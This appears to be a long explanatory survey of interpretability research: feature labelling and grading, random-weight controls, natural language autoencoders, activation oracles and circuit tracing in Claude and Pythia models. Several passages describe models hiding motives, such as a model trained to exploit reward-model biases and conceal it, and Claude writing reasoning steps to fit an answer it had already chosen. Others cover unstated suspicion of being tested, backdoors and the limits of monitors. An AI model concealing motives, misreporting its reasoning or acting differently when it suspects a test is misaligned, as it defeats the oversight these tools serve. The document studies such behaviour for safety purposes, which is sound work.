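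The essay *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. It compares the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" to calling water "the drowning liquid", because it estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that fewer than 10% of the feature's activations have much to do with the bridge.

Both sides can be right. Suppose a tenth of a feature's activations have strength 10 and fit the label, and the rest have strength 0.5 and don't. The label fits 10% of the activations but 69% of their total strength. The label may be good enough for steering the model with the feature, since steering uses high values, but it is much less useful for an alarm.

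Templeton and colleagues found a feature for errors in code that fires on a misspelled variable name and on division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. An alarm triggered whenever the feature fired would produce too many false positives, and raising the threshold would miss some real errors. The team had not established that the feature covers every kind of code error, and suspected that other features cover the rest.

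Sensitivity is harder to measure, as Templeton and colleagues explain, because it requires an unbiased sample of text that contains the concept. Text that researchers or a model write for the test may express the concept unusually clearly. A feature may also represent something narrower than its label, so it won't fire on some text that fits the label. The essay suggests searching a large body of text for the exact words "Golden Gate Bridge" and recording how often the feature fires. That would be easy and worth doing, but deception has no equivalent phrase to search for. The first-letter experiments on absorption avoided this problem because a word's spelling determines which feature should fire.

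### How language models write and grade labels

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so researchers have language models do most of the work. The usual procedure, which Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe and use, has four steps:

1. Run a large body of text through the model and record where the feature fires.
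2. Show a language model some of these passages and ask it to explain what the feature responds to. The answer becomes the label.
3. Give a language model the label and a new set of passages, and have it predict where the feature fires.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

OpenAI researchers introduced the original version in 2023. In it, the grading model predicts the feature's strength, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Other versions need less compute because the model only classifies examples. In detection, it picks out the passages that contain activating tokens. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. Researchers often summarise the result as an AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen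 incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A good score shows that the label predicts the feature's activity on similar text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the score doesn't show whether the label captures what the feature does or only something correlated with it. A label that captures only a correlation may stop predicting the feature's activity when the text changes.

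A label can also score well when the feature has low sensitivity. The narrow "lying" feature is inactive on 99,900 passages, 905 of which contain a lie. A random sample of 50 of these passages will more often than not include no lies. In that case, the label "lying" would score almost perfectly, although the feature misses nine lies in ten. A better test would deliberately include passages that fit the label but do not activate the feature.

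### A control with random weights

Heap and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on the model having learned anything. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. In another version they kept the learned word embeddings and randomised the rest, and in a third they used the models as they were before training. They then trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams and graded the labels of 100 features from each SAE.

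The fuzzing scores for the random models were often close to those for the trained ones, especially among the larger models. Variance explained was similar too. Fuzzing scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

The control suggests an explanation. A random network still gives the word "bridge" the same starting vector each time. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, **x** = **Dz**, where most entries of **z** are zero, then multiplying it by any matrix **W** gives **Wx** = (**WD**)**z**. The directions have changed, but the sum is just as sparse. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "bridge" in a network that has learned nothing, and the label "the word bridge" will be accurate. (Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and left open which effect matters more.)

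The experiment shows that a high average score is not evidence that a dictionary has found something the model learned. It doesn't show that the labels are false, or that SAEs find only simple features in trained models. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each feature, and found that the trained models' features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while the random models' features stayed tied to one or a few. The experiment also doesn't undermine steering results such as *Golden Gate Claude*, since a random network has no sensible behaviour to steer.

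The gap between trained and random models was clearer in the smallest Pythia models, and *Towards Monosemanticity* had earlier reported a clear gap in its one-layer model. The gap narrows with size, which is unfortunate because the models that matter most for safety are much larger than any Heap and colleagues tested.

### Turning an activation into sentences

A label describes one feature, but an activation may contain hundreds. In May 2026 Anthropic researchers published a method that dispenses with the dictionary and describes the whole activation in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call it a natural language autoencoder (NLA). It has two modules:

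- The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers insert the activation where the model would normally take in a word, and the verbalizer writes four or five short pieces of text.
- The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads only the text and produces a vector.

If *V* is the verbalizer, *R* the reconstructor and *z* the text, training minimises

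$$\text{loss} = \text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{x} - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(\mathbf{x}),$$

where the activation **x** has been scaled to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which favours texts from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation more accurately.

This loss does not require the text to be readable. Two untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of text snippets and trained both modules on these. The prompt asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. The researchers admit that the prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to this starting point. For three Claude models, the finished NLAs explained between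 60% and 80% of the variance, compared with 30% to 40% after training on the summaries alone.

The researchers tried the method on puzzling behaviors whose causes they could check in other ways. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's text referred to the user as Russian long before the answer began, which made the researchers suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

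In another case, Claude reported that a sum came to 491 although a rigged tool had returned 492. The NLA's text suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and reused it, and a separate method for tracing the computation supported this.

Editing the NLA's explanation can also change what the model does. According to one explanation, Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit words in the explanation with mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to Claude's activations. Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

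A second experiment gives stronger evidence because the edit didn't name the new answer. A prompt asked for an odd number but mentioned a reward for even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation made Claude give odd numbers more often. But the task is simplified, and the researchers found the behaviour brittle and apparently couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld also note that the added vector may simply act like an extra instruction in the prompt. If so, the experiment would show that the vector affects Claude's choice, but not that Claude held the belief the text described.

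### Unstated suspicion of a test

The most important use of NLAs so far has been to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that the engineer who plans to retire it is having an affair, and testers watch whether it blackmails him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and did not mention a test, but the NLA's text for that run included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

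To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from Claude's side of each conversation and had the NLA describe the activation at each. They counted a conversation as aware if a grading model found a reference to testing in any description. More than 5% of conversations counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 Claude never mentioned a test. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding. The rate was under 1% for ordinary use of claude.ai by people who had agreed to share their data.

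Nobody can directly observe whether Claude suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure of suspicion changed as expected. When they made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, the measured rate of suspicion fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise. The rate also rose when they added a direction for "being tested" to Claude's activations and fell when they subtracted it.

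The steering result is weaker than it looks because the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The verbalizer may just have been describing the added vector.

Šekrst and Geld object that all these checks show only that some internal state differs between tests and real use. That state could represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark and still respond in the same way. Some of the descriptions fit this reading. For example, the grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness, but a model could recognise a familiar format without concluding that it is being tested. The realism edits don't rule out this explanation, because they changed the format too.

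The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled, a choice they call arbitrary. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, sampling 50 tokens would flag 26% of conversations and sampling 500 would flag 95%. The percentages are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't give the probability that Claude thinks it is in a test.

In the blackmail test, the NLA's descriptions mentioned awareness of being tested less often than Claude stated it openly. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to Claude's statement didn't mention it. Since the NLA missed awareness that Claude had stated, if an NLA's descriptions don't mention awareness, that is poor evidence that a model doesn't suspect a test.

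### The auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs can help uncover a hidden motive. Researchers had earlier trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

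Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the auditor. It won if its report established that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon. According to Anthropic, auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs helped them find, for instance, a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the odd behaviours.

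This is a real advantage on a difficult task, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The auditor still failed more than five times out of six.
- The researchers read a layer where earlier work had located the relevant concept. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.
- They had extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which is the kind of evidence that an NLA provides.
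- The verbalizer began as a copy of the model under audit, so it had absorbed the same invented documents. It might have drawn on its own memory of them instead of reading the activation.

The last point matters more to anyone who wants to know what the activation contained than to an auditor, who benefits from the clue either way. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditors found. When the auditors could search the pretraining documents alone, searching worked so well that the NLA added nothing.

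### Whether good reconstruction means true text

Šekrst and Geld argue that an NLA's text may identify an activation without describing it, as a passport number identifies its holder, since training only requires the text to contain enough information for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation.

The text from NLAs contains a lot of information about the original passage. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a language model saw only the text from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. It picked the true continuation of the passage from ten options at least 96% of the time. But when another language model compared the text with the passage, it judged between 76% and 93% of the claims to be unsupported or contradicted. For example, one passage gave a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell,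 but the NLA's text gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other wrong names.

Those rates overstate how often the NLAs are wrong about the activation, because a correct claim about what the model expects next would count as unsupported if the passage didn't imply it. But invented names are plainly false, and more training doesn't seem to remove them. Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims and writing errors became more common as reconstruction improved in three open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in Claude models. Neither team saw the decline one would expect if accurate reconstruction required true statements.

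*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) replaced individual claims with false ones, one at a time, and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. In an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. Dingeto calls this a lower bound, because a related check had only a 28% chance of detecting a topic known to be present. A crude correction for that would raise the figure to only 7% or 8%. Paraphrasing the text did little damage, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the general topic.

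Part of the reason may be that the activation doesn't contain the details. A linear probe recovered specific facts from it about a third as accurately as the general topic. If the verbalizer has learned to write detailed text, it has to make up any details the activation lacks. The reconstructor does best by ignoring unreliable names, and the verbalizer is then not rewarded for getting a name right.

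In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) draws a similar distinction between identifying an activation and telling true accounts of it from false ones. He used the reconstructor to judge which of two texts fitted an activation better. The NLA's own text fitted better than texts written for other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it fitted better than a copy of itself with one claim falsified only 60% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is hard to distinguish from chance. The test also treats the NLA's original text as true, although it probably already contained errors. Still, a monitor who trusted the reconstruction score would often miss an additional error.

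Most of the specific claims in an NLA's text therefore need checking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims are true more often, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They recommend using the text to form hypotheses and testing those by other means. But they could measure accuracy only for claims about the passage, which can be checked by reading it. The claims that matter most for safety are about the model's reasoning, which cannot be checked that way.

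The two modules might also develop a private code, in which words mean one thing to the reconstructor and another to a human reader. Tests on real models have found little sign of this. For example, translating the text into French barely harmed the reconstruction in Claude's NLAs. However, Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on artificial data, where the reconstruction depended on false statements. The codes stopped working with a separately trained reconstructor, so swapping the reconstructor is a useful check.

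### Changing the reward

Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true statement. Suppose **μ** is the average of all the activations that fit a given text. Lek and colleagues show that the lowest loss the reconstructor can expect is

$$2 - 2\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu} \rVert.$$

If an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, the four directions average to zero, so the lowest expected loss is 2. A verbalizer that correctly writes "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right also average to zero, so this accurate description leaves the lowest expected loss at 2.

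Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards text that helps to remove the noise. Knowing that the activation is horizontal then helps the reconstructor. In three open models, this method kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the increase in unsupported claims, though it still doesn't reward text for being true.

Dingeto instead trains the model under study to keep chosen facts readable by a linear probe, which can then be used to check the verbalizer's text. In experiments on the small Pythia 160M, the probe still detected false claims after an adversary had edited the text to raise its reconstruction score. However, developers would have to choose the facts in advance, and so would lose the main advantage of NLAs, which is that they can reveal something nobody thought to look for.

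### Asking the activation a question

Activation oracles are language models that answer a researcher's question about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train them on examples with known answers. They might instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, extract an activation from the conversation, and train the oracle to report the topic. Oracles are more direct than NLAs because they answer a researcher's question, but they have to generalise from these known cases to hidden motives.

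Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers into oracles by training them further on such questions. These did better than oracles without any earlier training on activations. But a simpler preparation, training the model to reproduce the words just before the activation, was often about as good and used fewer resources.

The oracles' scores shifted by about 10% in either direction when the researchers slightly reworded a question. The oracles also gave invented answers confidently. For example, when asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one gave a false explanation about memorable brand names. Leading questions make invented answers harder to detect, because the oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question alone. An NLA's unprompted statement that a user seems to be Russian is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" when asked if the user is Russian.

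Both methods may miss information that a model can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to name the trigger even if other techniques can detect it. An NLA also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to read every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

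### Descriptions tested on auditing tasks

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests closer to what an auditor needs. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, the model guessed more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. The activations therefore held information that the model couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so on these questions an NLA would add less for a stronger model.

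Results on all the tests improved rapidly during the first 100 training steps. After that, the results for book periods and hidden steps in mathematical reasoning got worse, even though reconstruction kept improving. An auditor therefore can't choose the best NLA by its reconstruction score.

Bazzani and Mossing also added a short final phase in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate and did little harm on most other tests, but using the same reward throughout training made the text vague and full of hedges. The reward covers only claims that a judge can check against the passage, so any effect on claims about the model's reasoning would be indirect.

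The researchers also tested whether the NLA's descriptions could show why a model had made a mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When it got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed, and a judge tried to predict this from the NLA's description. Neither longer training nor any of the improvements to the method made the predictions much better. Bazzani and Mossing cite earlier work in which NLAs and several other techniques were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

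## Whether features reflect the model's computation

A feature can have an accurate label and still play no part in what the model does. Researchers make three claims about features, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before:

- The feature tracks a concept, meaning that it is active when the concept is present.
- The feature influences the output, meaning that changing it changes what the model writes.
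- The model uses the feature, meaning that the model's own computation runs through it when nobody interferes.

A feature can track a concept without influencing the output. For example, a feature might perfectly track whether an arithmetic question is in French. If the layers that compute the sum don't use that feature, setting it to zero won't change the number in the answer.

A feature can also influence the output without matching any internal variable. Suppose the model computes with a direction **v**, and the dictionary contains a feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to **v**. If the feature's strength is 5, setting it to zero removes 5 × 0.6 = 3 units along **v**. The output changes, but only because the feature overlaps with **v**.

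A developer only needs a feature that tracks deception to detect it, or one that influences deception to steer it. Predicting what a model will do in an untested situation is harder because the developer needs to know which internal variables the model uses. A feature that only overlaps with one of these variables may stop matching it in the new situation.

### Attribution and ablation

Claude 3 Sonnet correctly completes "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" with "Sacramento". To find out which features mattered, Templeton and colleagues measured the model's preference as the difference *D* between the logits of "Sacramento" and "Albany", its most likely alternative among single-token capitals. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities.

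Ablating a feature shows directly how much *D* falls without it, but this takes a separate run for every active feature at every token. Attribution is a much faster estimate:

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\big(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} D\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓ*D* lists how fast *D* changes as each number in the activation changes. Its dot product with the feature's direction **d**ᵢ gives the change in *D* per unit of the feature. Multiplying this by the feature's strength *f*ᵢ gives the feature's attribution, an estimate of its total contribution to *D*. A feature with strength 4 that raises *D* by 0.5 per unit has an attribution of 2.

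The estimate assumes that *D* would keep changing at the same rate until the feature reached zero. Suppose two features each contribute 3 to *D*, but a later layer caps the total at 4. Slightly weakening either feature doesn't change *D*, so both have an attribution of 0. Removing either one entirely, as ablation does, lowers *D* from 4 to 3.

In the Kobe Bryant example, the same five features, including those for California and the Lakers, had the highest attribution and the largest ablation effects, though in a different order. The two top-ten lists shared eight features. Across the case studies, the correlation between the two methods was 0.8. This makes attribution a good way to shortlist features. But both methods measure influence, so their agreement isn't evidence that the model uses the features.

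Templeton and colleagues got better evidence from a second question, which asked the model for the biggest rival of Kobe Bryant's team. The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalry and competition, but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. We would expect this change if the features carried particular steps of the reasoning, but not if they were only general associations with the player.

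The method doesn't always work this well. Comparing "Sacramento" with a different token sometimes identified features for trivia questions or place names in general. These features may make the model more likely to name a city at all. On some other prompts, the top features represented only the input or the output.

Even in the successful case, the result is a list of features at one layer. Researchers still need to trace the connections between features to show that the Kobe Bryant feature activates the Lakers feature, or that the Lakers feature activates the one for California.

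### Why extreme steering is weak evidence

Steering experiments such as *Golden Gate Claude* may not show whether a feature reflects the model's normal computation. Setting a feature to ten times its highest observed value may change the model's behavior in ways unrelated to the feature's normal role.

Amplifying a feature in an experiment can produce effects that never occur in normal use, partly because neurons have thresholds. Suppose a feature never exceeds a strength of 2 on real text, and a later neuron responds only when the feature exceeds 15. If an experiment sets the feature to ten times its maximum, its strength is 20 and the neuron fires, which never happens on real text.

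Overlap between directions is another reason. If a feature's maximum strength is 4 and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 to that of an unrelated concept, the feature normally adds at most 0.4 to that concept. Setting the feature to ten times its maximum adds 4, which could be as much as the concept's normal strength. The model might then behave as if the unrelated concept were present.

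Changing a feature within its normal range avoids most of this. It is even better to predict where and when the change should have an effect, because a large change that simply forces an effect is less likely to match the prediction by accident.

### How circuit tracing works

An SAE describes the state of a model at one layer, but not how the model gets from that state to the next. Many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, lie between two SAE features. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed addressing this with transcoders. Because a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, its features can replace the neurons in the analysis, and researchers can calculate directly from the weights how one feature affects another. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity,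 faithfulness and interpretability.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this idea to whole models at Anthropic. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With **x** for the residual stream, **a** for the feature strengths and **ŷ** for the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ,

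$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(\mathbf{W}^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \mathbf{W}^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a}^{k}.$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. As with an SAE, training penalises the use of many features and reduces the reconstruction error, which here is summed over all layers.

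The researchers then replace all of the model's MLPs with the transcoder and leave attention unchanged. They call the result the replacement model. On an 18-layer research model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because they included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

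That 50% is for the research model, not for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the small commercial model that Anthropic studied next. For Haiku, Anthropic reports a reconstruction error of 21.7% with 30 million features, compared with 11.5% for the research model. The Haiku transcoder therefore fits less closely, even though it uses about 235 active features per token, compared with the research model's 88.

Because these errors build up from layer to layer, Ameisen and colleagues make a separate, corrected version for each prompt, the local replacement model. It includes two things taken from the real model's run on that prompt:

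- Error terms, which add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and token.
- Frozen attention patterns, which fix how much each token draws on each earlier one. The researchers also freeze the divisors that the model uses to rescale its activations.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt because it is built to, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

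When everything else is frozen, the features' thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left. This makes it possible to draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. The connection from one feature to another equals the first feature's strength multiplied by a fixed weight. The connections into a feature add up to its strength before the threshold.

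Suppose a feature that makes the model say "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a Texas feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a feature for saying a capital, and 0.3 from an error term. The "Austin" feature's strength is then 3.5. Researchers can explain 3.2 of that but not the remaining 0.3, because an error term has no inputs to trace.

A full graph can have millions of connections, so the next step is to prune it. The researchers make all connections positive and scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If **A** is the resulting table of connections, the influence of every node on every other one, along paths of any length, is

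$$\mathbf{B} = \mathbf{A} + \mathbf{A}^2 + \mathbf{A}^3 + \cdots = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{A})^{-1} - \mathbf{I}.$$

The researchers keep the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, a cut-off they call arbitrary. This typically removes nine in ten nodes. Hundreds often remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram of the groups.

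The diagram is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by strengthening or suppressing groups of features in that model and checking whether the other groups and the output change as the diagram predicts.

### What tracing found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku, asking it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question similar to the Kobe Bryant one. In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that doesn't pass through Texas, so the model seems to reason in two steps and use a memorised association at the same time.

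When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for saying a capital barely changed. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, found by asking the same question about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a list of important features, because replacing one intermediate step led the later steps to produce the right answer for the new state. Swaps that replaced Texas with something other than a US state needed a stronger intervention.

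An experiment with poetry tested where in the text a feature affects the output. Given a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", Haiku ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green" at one token after another, but this affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. If the intervention were just forcing a word into the text, it should have worked at other tokens too, so this is good evidence that the model uses these features to plan. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

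Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features determines that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Others estimate the size of the sum, and combining the two results gives 95. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit but ends in 8, as if the final digits were 9 and 9. That fits the graph, but reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, when the same logic predicts 92. The graph seems right in its general structure but not accurate enough to predict every answer.

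These examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs can therefore show that a mechanism exists, but failing to find a harmful mechanism doesn't show that the model lacks one.

### When written reasoning runs backwards

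Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers would like to use it to check what a model is doing. Tracing can reveal cases where this reasoning is misleading. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the two papers, describes a maths problem in which Claude first decides what number the calculation should reach and then finds steps that lead there. A reader would assume that the steps had produced the number.

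A chain of plausible steps can lead to a number that the model produced for other reasons, so checking each line of the working might not reveal the mismatch. We can't tell from this single case how often written reasoning is misleading, but it does show that the difference between that reasoning and the model's computation is sometimes visible in the model's internals.

### How much the perturbation tests prove

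Some of the tests in these papers are almost certain to succeed. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, which activates C. Researchers calculate the connection from A to B from fixed weights and then keep attention frozen during the test, so the test largely repeats the calculation, and suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B. Only the effects on C and on the model's output are real evidence. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put the most weight on changes in the output.

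The researchers also had some freedom in designing the tests. They usually changed a whole group of features at once, chose the layer where the change had the largest effect, and checked only whether other groups rose or fell. Setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so they used negative multiples of the features' original strength, which are values the features never have on real text. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that zero did too little because their interventions reach only part of each mechanism, which is plausible. In the Dallas study, at least, the researchers chose the labels and groups before they saw the results.

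Ameisen and colleagues tried to measure faithfulness more systematically. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is fairly high, though connections that were almost certain to pass this test may have raised it.

They also made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, then compared how the activations responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees), and the differences grew considerably over the following layers. The sizes of the responses diverged even more than their directions, perhaps because the local replacement model keeps its rescaling frozen.

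Larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs better, but the local replacement models built from them were, if anything, slightly less faithful. A developer who chose a dictionary by its reconstruction error could therefore end up with a worse account of how the model works.

### Computation spread across layers

Training puts little pressure on a language model to represent each concept in a single layer. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many concepts are in cross-layer superposition, meaning that several layers each contribute part of the representation. A dictionary trained on one layer's MLP would find only fragments of these concepts. Training it on the residual stream instead helps, but the residual stream at any given layer still lacks whatever later layers add.

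Cross-layer transcoders reduce repeated features by letting one feature write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in the first layer. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3, which makes the graph much easier to read.

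The shorter graph may also be wrong. In the longer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then kept strengthening each other. The shorter graph doesn't show this. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer transcoder produces the right output through a different computation.

*Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful*, a LessWrong forum post about a one-week project, tested whether a cross-layer transcoder's features reflect the computation of a toy model that computes logical functions with a known circuit. The transcoder's output was correct, but it replaced the multi-step circuit with a sum of single steps, leaving out the intermediate steps. According to the post, common sparsity penalties can favour this result.

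For example, suppose feature A writes a vector of length 3 to one layer. It also triggers feature B, which is always active at the same strength as A and writes a vector of length 4 to the next layer. The penalty grows with the combined length of everything a feature writes. With two features, the lengths add up to 3 + 4 = 7. If A writes both vectors, its combined length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and B is no longer needed. Ameisen and colleagues pass each feature's total through a function that levels off, but merging the features still lowers the penalty. The same arithmetic causes absorption in SAEs.

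The post's evidence from real language models is preliminary. For some behaviours, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders implied sharply different circuits, which can't both be complete and accurate. This doesn't mean the per-layer version is right. Ameisen and colleagues found that the two kinds predicted the direction of changes in their research model similarly well.

### Connections the model never uses

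An attribution graph covers one prompt. Researchers would prefer a wiring diagram that holds for all prompts. The direct weight between two transcoder features never changes, but these weights are hard to use as a wiring diagram because millions of features share one residual stream. Their directions overlap, so nearly every feature has some weight to nearly every later one, including features that are never active on the same text. These interference weights can be large without ever affecting the model's behaviour. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues were already worried that interference weights would obstruct the study of circuits.

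Ameisen and colleagues looked at the weights of 1,000 features in the research model over about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share connected features that were never active together in that sample. To filter out such weights, they multiply the weight *V* from feature *i* to feature *j* by a measure of how often the two are active together:

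$$V^{\text{adjusted}}_{ij} = \frac{\text{average of } a_i a_j}{\text{average of } a_j}\; V_{ij}$$

If features *i* and *j* are never active on the same token, the adjusted weight between them is zero. This makes the remaining connections much easier to interpret, but it also removes some that matter. For example, if one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so the formula removes their connection.

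In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress the features for being unable to answer. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features are inactive, but a standard attribution graph shows only active features. They found the mechanism by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin. This method depends on knowing what to compare. If a model did something harmful because a feature had suppressed its tendency to refuse, a standard graph could easily omit the cause.

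Individual graphs are also hard to combine into a general account. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. The circuit for one prompt may therefore use different features from the circuit for another, even when the output is the same.

### Attention and unusual inputs

Attention determines which earlier tokens the model draws on and copies information from them. Researchers who freeze the attention patterns can trace the copied information, but not how those tokens were selected. Sometimes the selection is the main thing to explain. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later contains the word "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that token because the word before it was "Aunt". Earlier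 methods could already explain this selection.

The failure is worse on a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that their graphs are "essentially useless" in many cases like these.

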